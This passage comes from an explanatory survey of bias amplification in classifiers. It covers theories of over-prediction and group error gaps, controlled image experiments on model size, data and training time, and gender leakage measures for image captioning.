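| Breast cancer | 63% | 1.81 | 3 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 66% | 1.15 | 9 | 8 |
| Drug use | 78% | 0.86 | 16 | 12 |

The agreement is rough, but over-prediction was clearly greatest where one class was most common and the classes were hardest to separate. The data does not fit the assumptions exactly. On the breast cancer data, for example, the classifier was 94% accurate, while the theoretical maximum at that distance is only about 83%. Leino and colleagues also chose datasets that roughly met the assumptions, so the comparison doesn't show how well the formula works on data that doesn't meet them.

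Research on uneven classes had found a related pattern in other kinds of classifier. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011), a study of decision trees, reports that over 26 datasets, predictions of the minority class were wrong 33.9% of the time, compared with 13.8% for predictions of the majority class. For the birds with *D* = 1, predictions of the minority class are wrong 37% of the time and predictions of the majority class 20%.

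### Too much weight on weak features

A trained classifier can also over-predict a class when the best possible classifier would not. Leino and colleagues showed this with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on a few training examples at a time. With unlimited data of the kind just described, logistic regression would arrive at the best possible classifier.

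With limited data, the weights of weak features were too large. A weak feature is one whose average differs little between the classes compared with its spread. If most weak features point to the same class, their excess weight can add up and make the classifier predict that class too often.

Suppose classes A and B are equally common and there are 100 weak features. Each feature averages 0 in class A and 1 in class B, with a variance of 10, so a single feature gives the right class only 56% of the time. The best classifier gives each feature a weight of 0.1 and adds a constant of −5. The total then averages −5 for class A and +5 for class B, and the classifier predicts B whenever the total is positive. It classifies 94% of each class correctly.

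Now suppose training raises the weights to 0.15 but leaves the constant at −5. The averages become −5 and +10, and the totals are more spread out. The classifier labels 15% of class A as B, but only 2% of class B as A. It predicts B 56% of the time, although B makes up half of the data. Its accuracy has fallen from 94% to 92%, so correcting the weights would both reduce the over-prediction and raise accuracy.

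Leino and colleagues ran experiments on artificial data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it, and all the weak features pointed to the same class. They varied the number and variance of the weak features and the number of training examples (100, 500 or 1,000), and averaged the results over 100 training runs.

The more weak features there were, the more the classifiers over-predicted the class that these features pointed to. The effect shrank with more training data, as the weights came closer to their best values. With 256 weak features, over-prediction appeared only when the features were noisy enough, so an imbalance in the number of features was not enough by itself to cause it. The noise level at which it appeared was higher for larger training sets. When the features were extremely noisy, training reduced their influence and the over-prediction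 declined again.

The training method also affected over-prediction. Leino and colleagues trained support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, by two methods. Those trained by stochastic gradient descent over-predicted about as much as logistic regression did, while those trained by sequential minimal optimisation showed little over-prediction. Logistic regression also over-predicted less, and under fewer conditions, when trained by a different method, L-BFGS. This is good evidence that gradient descent contributed to the over-prediction, at least on this artificial data.

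### Removing weak features

Because the second kind of over-prediction results from badly chosen weights, Leino and colleagues tried to remove it by discarding features. They first measured each feature's influence, which is how much the output changes on average when the feature changes slightly. One method, feature parity, removes the least influential features pointing to the majority class until each class has the same number of features. The other, "experts", keeps only the features with the strongest influence in each direction. It chooses how many to keep in each direction to minimise over-prediction without reducing accuracy on the training data.

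The same treatment applies to a deep network, since its last layer is a linear classifier that uses features computed by the earlier layers. Leino and colleagues trained VGG16 to predict the "attractive" label in the CelebA celebrity portraits. The two answers were almost equally common, but the network's predictions were 7.7 percentage points more skewed than the data. The experts method reduced this excess to 0.2 points, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%.

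The table shows the effect of the experts method on CelebA and some of the other datasets, with over-prediction in percentage points. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures, from which the researchers used only birds and frogs. They used deep networks for the first two rows and logistic regression for the rest.

| Data | Common class | Over-prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 50.4% | 7.7 → 0.2 | 79.6% → 79.9% |
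| CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 1.8 → 0.4 | 93.0% → 94.0% |
| Prostate | 51.0% | 47.3 → 10.0 | 52.7% → 90.2% |
| Smokers | 51.9% | 47.4 → 8.0 | 50.0% → 59.0% |
| Colon | 64.5% | 23.1 → 22.6 | 58.5% → 58.7% |
| Artificial | 50.0% | 24.1 → 23.6 | 74.9% → 74.8% |

The original classifiers for the prostate and smokers data gave nearly every example the same label, even though the classes were almost equally common. Removing features greatly reduced this skew in both cases. These results show that a large skew isn't always necessary for accuracy.

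They are weaker evidence that overweighted weak features caused the skew. The experts method searches for the set of features with the least over-prediction, so it might reduce the skew whatever the cause. It also had almost no effect on the artificial data, which the researchers had built to contain this problem. Feature parity did somewhat better there, reducing over-prediction to 17.2 points and raising accuracy to 77.9%. On CelebA, where the features were almost evenly divided between the classes, feature parity changed nothing.

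For comparison, Leino and colleagues used ℓ1 regularisation, a standard technique that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero. On the colon data, it increased over-prediction from 23.1 to 35.5 points but raised accuracy from 58.5% to 64.5%. It raised accuracy by exaggerating the skew as far as possible. The figures match those of a classifier that always gives the majority answer, which is right 64.5% of the time and over-predicts that answer by the remaining 35.5 points.

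### How gradient descent treats a rare class

Gradient descent can also favour a common class early in training simply because there are more examples of it. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a classifier on data with 60 examples of one class for every example of the other. Within the first pass through the data, it learned to label the common class correctly. Its accuracy on the rare class fell to zero and stayed there for some time.

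Each step of gradient descent follows the combined gradient of all the examples, which is the direction that reduces their total error fastest. A step may therefore increase the error on the rare class if it reduces the error on the common class by more. Francazi and colleagues showed that a very small step reduces the error on both classes only if

1 + *C* × cos *α* > 0

for each class. Here *α* is the angle between the two classes' gradients, and *C* is the length of the other class's gradient divided by the length of this one's. At the start of training, *C* is roughly proportional to the imbalance in the data. If the common class has a gradient 60 times as long, the rare class improves only when the angle is less than about 91 degrees. With gradients of equal length, both classes improve at any angle below 180 degrees.

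This suggests rescaling the two gradients to the same length before adding them. Francazi and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, the error on both classes then falls steadily, and the initial drop disappeared in their experiment. However, training usually uses small batches of examples instead of the whole dataset. A batch contains few examples of the rare class, so their gradient points in a more random direction, and rescaling its length does not fix this unless the batches are large.

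As long as the classifier gets every rare example wrong, it gives the common answer 100% of the time. By Leino and colleagues' definition, this is an amplification of only 1.6 percentage points when the ratio of common to rare examples is 60 to 1, because the common class already makes up 98.4% of the data. At a ratio of 3 to 1, it would be 25 points. The over-prediction can disappear later, when the gradient of the common class is small enough for the classifier to learn the rare one.

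### Gaps in error between groups

Two newer theories also use the term "bias amplification", but they do not measure answer frequencies. As the COMPAS example showed, a model can give each answer as often as that answer is correct and still have a higher error rate for one group than for another.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, studied gaps of this kind. They took their measure from Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, who had compared a model trained on two groups together with models trained on each group separately. One group may be harder to predict than the other even for a model of its own. Amplification here means that joint training makes the gap between the groups larger than this:

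amplification = (gap in error with one joint model) / (gap in error with separate models).

If the separate models have errors of 10 and 14 and the joint model has errors of 11 and 19, the ratio of the joint model's error gap to the separate models' gap is 8/4 = 2. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification, and a ratio below 1 as the reverse.

Subramonian and colleagues calculated this ratio for ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. Because the model outputs a number, it has no majority answer to over-predict. Each group has its own true weights, spread of features and amount of random noise in the labels. To imitate networks of different sizes, the researchers first combined the features into a chosen number of random mixtures. The model then learned one weight per mixture, so the number of mixtures is its number of parameters.

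The theory gives the expected error for each group as the solution to a set of equations, which usually have to be solved by computer. It assumes that the features follow bell curves and that the numbers of examples, features and parameters are all very large, with fixed ratios between them. It also assumes that the features of both groups vary along the same directions, though the amounts can differ. In simulations with as few as 400 training examples, the measured errors were close to the predicted ones.

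The joint model could amplify the gap even when the groups were the same size, depending on the numbers of features and parameters per training example. Regression models of this kind tend to make especially large errors when they have as many parameters as training examples, because that is barely enough to fit every example exactly, including the noise.

With 1,000 training examples, 500 from each group, and 1,200 features, each separate model has as many parameters as training examples at 500 parameters. The gap between the separate models then becomes very large, so the ratio of the joint model's gap to theirs falls below 1. The joint model reaches the same point at 1,000 parameters, where its own gap becomes very large and the ratio rises well above 1. The same data can therefore show amplification or its reverse, depending on the size of the model.

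For models with many more parameters than examples, the ratio stayed above 1 if there were also more features than examples. It was highest when the numbers of features and examples were about equal. It was close to 1 for very small models. Strong penalties on large weights and short training, which the researchers simulated by changing the penalty, also kept it close to 1.

A high ratio does not necessarily mean a large gap. In one special case, the ratio is approximately *c*/|*c* − 1|, where *c* is the amount of label noise in the second group divided by the amount in the first. The ratio is 2 when the second group has twice as much noise, and 11 when it has 1.1 times as much. The joint model's gap is proportional to *c*, so it is smaller in the second case, but the ratio is higher because the gap between the separate models is close to zero.

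Subramonian and colleagues also considered a minority that made up 10% of the data. The groups shared some features, but the minority's labels also depended on features that were always zero for the majority, so the majority's examples gave no information about those features. For some ratios of features to examples, the joint model remained less accurate for the minority however many parameters it had.

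They tested the theory on more realistic data using Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. A small image network had to decide whether each digit was between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9. In the training data, the researchers reversed 5% of the labels for red digits and 25% of those for green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had considerably different error rates. A single network trained on both colours did about equally well on each, as the theory had predicted, because it could learn about green digits from the cleaner labels of the red ones. But joint training reduced the gap here, which is the reverse of amplification, so the experiment does not test the theory's predictions about when joint training makes the gap larger.

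### Predictors that fit the majority

Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, define amplification by what a model has learned. They call a predictor "stereotypical" if it fits the majority and neglects features that matter only for the minority. Such a predictor will tend to give the common answer too often if the minority is a class, such as a rare species. But its answer frequencies could still be correct if the minority is a group of people for whom both answers occur.

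The theory assumes that the majority has both more examples and more varied data. To see why both matter, suppose that 90% of the examples belong to the majority, and that a linear model has one feature that varies only in the majority, with a variance of 4, and another that varies only in the minority, with a variance of 1. How fast gradient descent learns each weight depends on the group's share of the examples times the feature's variance, which is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for the majority and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the minority.

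With a step size of 0.25, each step removes 90% of the remaining error in the majority's weight but only 2.5% of the remaining error in the minority's. After two steps, the majority's weight is within 1% of its correct value, while the minority's still has 95% of its original error, so the model is now a stereotypical predictor. The minority's weight needs about 182 steps to get within 1%, compared with about 16 if the model had trained on the minority alone.

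Bachoc and colleagues proved similar results for a broader range of models. Under their assumptions, the predictor that best fits all the data is close to the stereotypical one, and there is a minimum amount of extra training a model needs to learn about the minority. They then measured this extra training on the datasets CIFAR-10, EuroSAT (satellite images) and Adult (census records). Larger models needed less, but still needed some.

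## Controlled image experiments: model size, data, training time and difficulty

The theories in the previous section describe classifiers far simpler than the networks that label photographs. To study those networks, researchers can build a dataset with an exactly known bias and vary one condition at a time. Hall and colleagues did this with ordinary datasets of small images.

### Colour inversion as an artificial group

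The images came from Fashion MNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing, and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain colour images of 10 and 100 kinds of object or animal. Hall and colleagues randomly assigned half of a dataset's categories to a positive class and the other half to a negative class, then trained a network to tell the two classes apart. Some splits are easier than others, so for most settings they trained 20 networks on different random splits and averaged the results. They trained 50 for the experiments on training time.

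To create two groups, the researchers inverted the colours of some pictures. They inverted each positive picture with probability 1/2 − ε and each negative picture with probability 1/2 + ε, so ε sets the strength of the bias. When ε is 0, inversion is unrelated to the class. When ε is 0.3, about 20% of positive pictures and 80% of negative ones are inverted. When ε is 1/2, all negative pictures and no positive ones are inverted, so inversion fully identifies the class.

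The experiments inverted randomly chosen pictures within each class, so the only link between inversion and class was the one set by ε. Photographs of women and men cooking, by contrast, also differ in clothing, rooms and much else, any of which could affect a model's predictions. The training and test pictures had the same ε, so if the predictions link inversion and class more strongly than the test labels do, the difference must come from the model and its training. Inversion was also easy to recognise. In preliminary tests, a network trained to detect it was right on 100% of Fashion MNIST pictures and 96% of CIFAR-100 pictures.

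Hall and colleagues used the directional score for the group's influence on the class prediction (A→T), calculated from top predictions. In this task the score has a simple form. Call a picture "typical" if its colours match the majority of its class, which means normal colours for a positive picture and inverted colours for a negative one. Then

amplification = (1/2 − ε) × *e*(atypical) − (1/2 + ε) × *e*(typical),

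where *e* is the error rate on each kind of picture. A mistake on an atypical picture strengthens the association, because it puts the picture in the class that usually has its colours. A mistake on a typical picture weakens the association. The table gives three invented networks for ε = 0.3, where 80% of the pictures are typical.

| Network | Errors on typical pictures | Errors on atypical pictures | Accuracy | Amplification |
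|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only inversion | 0% | 100% | 80% | +20 points |
| Ignores inversion | 10% | 10% | 90% | −6 points |
| Uses inversion and content | 5% | 30% | 90% | +2 points |

The second and third networks are equally accurate, but one dampens the bias and the other amplifies it. Mistakes unrelated to the group always count as dampening. At this level of bias, a network amplifies only if its error rate on atypical pictures is more than four times its rate on typical ones.

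### Strength of the bias

Hall and colleagues first varied ε, using an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) on Fashion MNIST and a 110-layer one (ResNet-110) on CIFAR-100. Neither network amplified the bias when ε was 0, and both consistently amplified it at intermediate values. On Fashion MNIST, amplification generally grew with ε until the bias was close to its maximum, then fell to zero at ε = 1/2. On CIFAR-100, it peaked at a lower ε and was negative at ε = 1/2.

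The results at ε = 0 and ε = 1/2 mostly follow from the definition. When ε is 0, there is no association to exaggerate. A network can amplify the bias by at most 1/2 − ε, which is 30 points when ε is 0.2, 10 points when it is 0.4, and zero when it is 1/2. On Fashion MNIST, therefore, amplification kept growing even as the maximum possible amount fell. Hall and colleagues suspect that the value on CIFAR-100 was negative because the network could not always recognise inversion. Every picture is typical when ε is 1/2, so any mistake lowers the score.

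The increase at intermediate values agrees with the 2017 role-labelling experiment, in which the activities with the most skewed training labels showed the most amplification.

### Model size and weight decay

Hall and colleagues next varied the capacity of the CIFAR-100 network, meaning how complicated a pattern it can learn. They changed the number of layers (from 8 to 110), the width of the layers (from 4 to 64 channels; the standard width is 16) and the weight decay (from 0.00001 to 0.01), and trained 20 networks for each setting. Weight decay shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step, so a higher value restricts what the network can learn.

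In all three experiments, amplification followed a V-shaped curve, lowest at medium capacity and higher on both sides. Networks with too little capacity could amplify the bias even more than networks with very high capacity.

The measurements do not show why, but Hall and colleagues suggest different reasons for low- and high-capacity networks. A low-capacity network has to rely on whatever is easiest to extract, which here is inversion. A high-capacity network can extract both the content and the inversion, and can reduce its training error further by using inversion to make its predictions more confident.

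The capacity with the least amplification was not the most accurate, as accuracy kept rising with depth and width over the whole range tested. Similarly, a weight decay of 0.00019 gave the best accuracy, while 0.00052, nearly three times as strong, gave the least amplification. Developers could therefore measure amplification when they choose such settings, as Hall and colleagues recommend, but they would need to know which group each example belongs to and might have to accept slightly lower accuracy.

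Later studies support parts of the V. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) describes an artificial task with adjustable difficulty. Larger models relied less on a misleading cue when difficulty was fixed, and models of a given size relied on it more as the task became harder. These results fit the left side of the V.

Iofinova and colleagues, whose work on celebrity portraits appeared earlier, reduced the networks' capacity by gradually removing weights during training. In networks that predicted all 40 attributes together, amplification rose slightly when they removed 90% to 95% of the weights, and more steeply beyond that. Accuracy did not fall. It was 90.4% for the full networks and 91.1% for those that had lost 99.5% of their weights. Removing weights made little difference in networks trained on a single attribute, which amplified bias more to begin with.

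Bell and Sagun found only the falling, left side of the V in their CIFAR-100 experiments. Widening a ResNet-18 lowered their ratio of error gaps from well above 1 to almost 1, while weight decay had almost no effect. Their ratio is not based on answer frequencies, so it need not follow the same curve.

### Training data and overconfidence

Hall and colleagues trained ResNet-110 on between a tenth and all of the CIFAR-100 training images, with 20 networks for each amount. They made more passes through the smaller sets so that every network was trained for the same number of updates. Accuracy rose steadily with more data, but amplification was highest at an intermediate amount.

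Bias amplification falls at the largest training set sizes because more data lets a network model the classes better. The fall at the smallest sizes is less expected. Hall and colleagues suspect that a network trained on very few images learns accidental patterns in them instead of the real association between inversion and class, and so has no bias to amplify.

At least two other explanations are possible. First, classifiers that fit their training data exactly may reproduce its label frequencies, and *Distributional Generalization* (2020) proposes that they do so within any groups they can distinguish. With ε at 0.3, such a network would label about 80% of the normally coloured test pictures as positive, and would show no amplification even though it had learned the bias. Second, a network trained on little data makes more mistakes of every kind, and by the formula above, mistakes on typical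 pictures contribute heavily to dampening. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

Hall and colleagues also tested overconfidence, which Jia and colleagues had suggested as a reason for the skew in their model's predicted probabilities. A network is overconfident if, for example, it is right only 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 90%. To measure this, Hall and colleagues sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

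Overconfidence was only weakly related to amplification, and the direction of the relation changed. Amplification fell as overconfidence rose among low-capacity networks, but rose with it among high-capacity networks. Shrinking the training set always made networks more overconfident, but amplification first rose and then fell. Iofinova and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between overconfidence and amplification on faces. Networks with 99.5% of their weights removed amplified bias more than the full networks, even though their average difference between confidence and accuracy was smaller (0.013 compared with 0.054).

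Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be a general cause of amplification in top predictions. This does not refute Jia and colleagues' conjecture, which was about the probabilities themselves.

### Training time

Developers often stop training early on large datasets, and a network stopped early may behave differently from one trained to the end. Hall and colleagues therefore followed 50 ResNet-110 networks through 500 passes over CIFAR-100, with ε at 0.3. Amplification was much higher early in training, declined gradually as accuracy improved, then rose slightly near the end. It also rose slightly each time the researchers reduced the learning rate (the size of the training steps), after 250 and 375 passes. They do not explain the rises at these two points.

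Splitting the accuracy by class and group showed that the networks became accurate on typical pictures very quickly, while their accuracy on atypical ones started very low and improved much more slowly. A network would behave this way if it began by using inversion alone, like the first network in the table, which amplifies the bias by 20 points. Hall and colleagues suspect that inversion comes first because it is the fastest way to reduce the training error. Inversion gives the wrong class for 20% of the pictures, so the networks can improve further only by learning about the content.

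They tested this idea by swapping the roles. The networks now had to say whether a picture had inverted colours, and the group depended on what the picture showed. If networks learn the easier feature first, they should start with the one the task requires and ignore the group. Another 50 networks did dampen the bias early in training, and most of the dampening disappeared later. The score's formula accounts for the early values below zero. If a network ignores the group and makes mistakes on 5% of the pictures of each kind, its score is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3 points.

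The swap is stronger evidence than the first curve alone because it changed only the task and kept the pictures and the strength of the association the same. It shows that early training does not always amplify bias.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied the same competition using strings of +1s and −1s as inputs. One rule, applied to some positions in the string, determined the correct class. A second, simpler rule, applied to other positions, gave the correct class for, for example, 90% of the training strings. The simpler the second rule was, or the more often it gave the correct class, the longer the network took to learn the first. With an unlimited supply of new strings, the network eventually learned the first rule even when the second gave the correct class 99% of the time.

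Two of their findings complicate the idea that a network learns an easy cue first and a harder one later. The network learned the simpler rule and the correct one at the same time when the rules came from a family that can be learned piece by piece. The part of the network that computed the simpler rule also remained after the network had learned the correct one. If the same is true of inversion, a fully trained network could still use inversion to classify pictures whose content is unclear.

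### Blending two pictures

Inversion is almost always easier to recognise than the content of a CIFAR-100 picture. To vary the difficulty directly, Hall and colleagues replaced it with a second picture. They chose two CIFAR-10 categories at random as the classes and two more as the groups, and blended one picture of each kind:

blend = *η* × group picture + (1 − *η*) × class picture.

In one of their examples, the class picture shows an airplane and the group picture shows a bird. Only the airplane is visible when *η* (eta) is 0, the bird is a faint shadow over it at 0.2, and only the bird is visible at 1. The number ε still sets how often a class appears with a particular group, so the researchers could vary the visibility of the group without changing how informative it was. They trained 20 networks for each setting, at three levels of bias.

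The networks dampened the bias when the group picture was faint. Once *η* passed 0.5, making the group more visible than the class, the score rose progressively and became positive. This is the paper's most direct evidence that amplification depends on how easy the group is to recognise compared with the class.

When *η* is 1, the group is the only evidence about the class, so the most accurate policy is always to choose the class that usually goes with that group. As in the example of people in heavy coats, but with a separate majority for each group, this should amplify the bias, here by 1/2 − ε. When *η* is 0, the networks cannot recognise the group, so their mistakes should be unrelated to it and slightly dampen the bias. Even the best possible classifier would therefore show some of the rise between these extremes.

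In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks rely on an easy cue more than an optimal classifier would. They generated data with two cues to the class and separately controlled each cue's reliability and the strength of its signal in the input. They then compared how closely a network's decisions and an optimal classifier's decisions followed each cue. In one experiment, one cue gave the right class 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the less reliable cue's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the cue with the stronger signal more than was optimal, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this tendency.

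The same happened with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where a ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable cue. Hermann and colleagues did not measure answer frequencies, but their results suggest that an easy group cue can cause more amplification than accuracy requires.

Hall and colleagues point out that developers usually cannot control this cause, the difficulty of recognising a class or a group. Measuring that difficulty might also require a model that predicts gender or another sensitive attribute, which developers may have good reasons not to build.

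### From two classes to many

Hall and colleagues state that their results cover only image tasks with two classes and two groups. Amplification can be larger in a model that answers questions, which may choose among thousands of answers. With two classes, the majority class already has at least half of the labels, so its share can grow by at most 50 percentage points. In the first VQA dataset, "2" made up 31% of the training answers to "how many" questions, so its share could grow by up to 69 points.

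Masking experiments on photographs support the finding about difficulty. Wang and Russakovsky, as described earlier, found that objects influenced gender predictions more when a mask hid the person. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, repeated the test with 12 COCO objects and a vision transformer, a newer type of network. As they hid more of each person, the directional score for the objects' influence on the gender prediction rose from −2.3 points to 1.0, 1.9 and then 6.0. The contribution of pixels outside the person to the prediction rose from 38% to 52%. An older network, VGG16, showed similar trends.

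Tokas and colleagues also ran a test with more possible answers, training nine kinds of network to recognise 205 imSitu activities. The directional score was slightly negative for all nine, between −0.05 and −0.17 percentage points. These figures are not as small as they look, because the average activity accounts for only about 0.5% of the images. This result is harder to reconcile with the blended pictures. A person's gender is presumably easier to recognise than which of 205 things they are doing, so we might expect gender to amplify the activity predictions.

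Two features of the test may explain the result. The researchers had left out every activity in which one gender outnumbered the other by at least three to one, and Hall and colleagues found less amplification when the bias was weak. A network choosing among 205 activities also makes many mistakes unrelated to gender, and these mistakes dampen the association between gender and activity. The paper's own measure, based on how accurately a second classifier can infer the predicted activity from gender, showed slight amplification for four networks and slight dampening for the other five.

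Counting questions in VQA resemble the blended pictures in which the group is easy to recognise. The type of question is obvious from its first words, while counting the objects can be hard. We would therefore expect the usual answer to influence predictions strongly. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that their language prior score hardly improved on counting questions when a model could use the image. It also fits the GQA-OOD result that a model given an accurate list of objects was no more likely to give a common answer when the correct one was rare. This is only an analogy, because neither study varied the difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

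The available studies of much larger models measure quantities related to bias amplification. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, which classify an image by finding the description that matches it best. The study measured accuracy on the subgroup each model handled worst, such as blond men in a test of hair colour. A second test, UrbanCars, had two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object. The table shows how strongly the models' results correlated with their size and with the amount of training data, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

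| Test | Model size | Amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Hair colour, worst subgroup | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, worst subgroup | 0.05 | 0.41 |

When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones were on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet but 4.2 points less accurate on the worst UrbanCars subgroup. Results on the worst subgroup varied widely, with accuracy rising in 12 comparisons and falling in 13. Training data quality also mattered. Models trained on a filtered set of about two billion captioned images scored 78.7% on the worst subgroup, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size.

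*Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (2024) reports that in larger versions of BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, gender had a medium or large effect on predictions for more occupations. In a version built on a language model trained to follow instructions, gender had a large effect for fewer occupations. The comparison covers only three models and does not include the skew in their training data.

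So neither study measures amplification. Mislabelling many blond men as not blond strengthens the association between blond hair and women in a model's predictions, but if the model also mislabels enough blond women as not blond, the association can still be no stronger than in the labels.

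## Image captioning: detecting amplification in whole sentences

The experiments so far compare labels from a fixed list, such as 66 objects or 212 activities, but a captioning model writes a whole sentence, and any word in it can carry an association with gender. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, point out that counting listed words would record "cooking" and "making dinner" as different activities and would count "not cooking" as cooking.

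The association can also lie in words that nobody thought to list. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, selected human captions from COCO in which women and men appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs. In their most skewed selection, 45 of the 50 captions about a man and a bed used a form of "lay" and 5 used a form of "sit", while the captions about women reversed these proportions. Measures based on gender and object labels detected no bias.

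Researchers therefore often test captions for leakage, which is how accurately a separate classifier can guess a person's gender from text or labels that do not state it.

### Guessing gender from labels

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach to bias amplification for object and activity recognition in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They trained one classifier to predict gender from an image's true labels alone, such as "oven, knife, bowl", and another to predict it from a recognition model's outputs for the same images. The data for both classifiers had equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

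Comparing leakage from the model's outputs directly with leakage from the true labels would be misleading, because a model makes mistakes, and random mistakes hide information about gender. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the model's predictions. Amplification is the leakage from the model's outputs minus the leakage from these degraded labels.

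On COCO, the second classifier guessed gender correctly 67.7% of the time from the true labels and 60.5% from the degraded labels. From the outputs of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects, it guessed correctly 70.5% of the time, an amplification of 9.9 percentage points. The ResNet-50 did not predict gender, so the 2017 co-occurrence score could not have measured this amplification.

The two measures can also differ on whether a correction works. Wang and colleagues applied RBA, the 2017 correction, to a model that predicted gender along with the objects. Leakage amplification was 12.9 points before and 13.2 after.

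### Amplification from balanced data

An obvious remedy is to balance the training data so that each object or activity appears equally often with women and men. Wang and colleagues removed images from both datasets until they were balanced, or nearly balanced for COCO. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the second classifier guessed gender correctly, and the amplification in percentage points.

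| Training data | From true labels | From degraded labels | From model outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but amplification stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models picked up unlabelled features, which nobody can balance directly. Suppose equal numbers of women and men are cooking, but many of the cooking pictures also show children. A model may then use the presence of a child to predict cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will predict cooking too often for women.

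In such a case the labels have no skew for the model to amplify. The association in its predictions comes from other parts of the images.

Wang and colleagues blacked out the people in COCO images. Amplification fell only from 9.9 points to 6.0, so a good deal of the information about gender came from the surroundings or the shape of the blacked-out area. Adversarial training, which penalises a network when a second network can predict gender from the first one's internal features, was more effective. It reduced amplification to 4.6 points on the original COCO data and 2.5 on the balanced data.

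The comparison between labels and outputs was somewhat uneven because the true labels recorded only whether an object was present, while the model's outputs were its raw scores for every object. A slightly raised score for "handbag" can help a classifier guess gender even if the score is too low for the system to output the label. Some of the measured amplification may therefore come from scores that users never see.

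### Masking the gender words

Hirota and colleagues adapted leakage to captions. Their measure, LIC (leakage for image captioning), uses four steps to compare a model's captions with human-written captions of the same images.

The method first replaces every word that states gender, such as "woman" or "he", with a neutral marker, so "a man with a guitar" becomes "a ___ with a guitar". It then replaces any word in the human captions that the model never uses with another marker, because people have larger vocabularies than captioning models. Next, it trains one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the model's captions. Finally, it scores both classifiers on captions held out from training and subtracts the human-caption score from the model-caption score.

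The score for the model's captions is

LIC_M = (1/*N*) Σ *cᵢ* × *rᵢ*,

where *N* is the number of captions and *cᵢ* is the probability that the classifier gives to the person's true gender. The term *rᵢ* is 1 if the classifier's guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a correct guess counts for more when the classifier is confident. The score for the human captions, LIC_D, has the same form, and

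LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D.

If the captions reveal nothing about gender, the classifier gives each gender a probability of 50% and is right half the time, for a score of 0.25. Hirota and colleagues multiply the scores by 100, so this baseline is 25.

An invented example with four images shows the calculation. The entries are the probabilities given to the true gender.

| Person in the image | Human caption | Model's caption |
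|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Woman 2 | 55% | 70% |
| Man 1 | 40% (wrong) | 70% |
| Man 2 | 65% | 40% (wrong) |

The human captions score (0.60 + 0.55 + 0 + 0.65)/4 = 0.45, and the model's captions score (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0)/4 = 0.55. LIC is the difference, 0.10, or 10 points. Both classifiers predicted three of the four genders correctly, but the classifier for the model's captions was more confident in its correct predictions.

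Hirota and colleagues tested nine captioning models on COCO. With their main classifier, all nine amplified gender bias. The LIC score was 3.7 for NIC, an early model also known as Show and Tell, and 9.2 for OSCAR, a later and more accurate one. All nine also amplified associations with skin tone, which annotators had labelled as lighter or darker. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues applied LIC to captioners trained partly on generated images.

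The highest gender score, 11.8, belonged to the Equalizer, a model designed to reduce gender bias.

### The Equalizer model

Captioning models often chose the word "man" or "woman" from the surroundings, and might write "man" for anyone on a snowboard. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built the Equalizer to rely on the person's appearance instead, and to write "person" when the appearance was unclear.

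They took NIC and added two penalties to its usual training. The first applies to copies of the training images in which a flat patch of colour hides the person. It is the difference between the model's probabilities for "woman" and "man", so it is zero only when they are equal. The second applies to the original images and is the probability of the wrong gender word divided by that of the right one. If the image shows a woman and the model gives "woman" 50%, "man" 20% and "person" 30%, the ratio is 0.4. The model can keep this penalty low and still give "person" a fairly high probability.

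The table compares the Equalizer with the same network trained on the same images without the penalties. It shows the percentage of captions with the right gender word, the wrong one, or neither.

| | Women: right | Wrong | Neither | Men: right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
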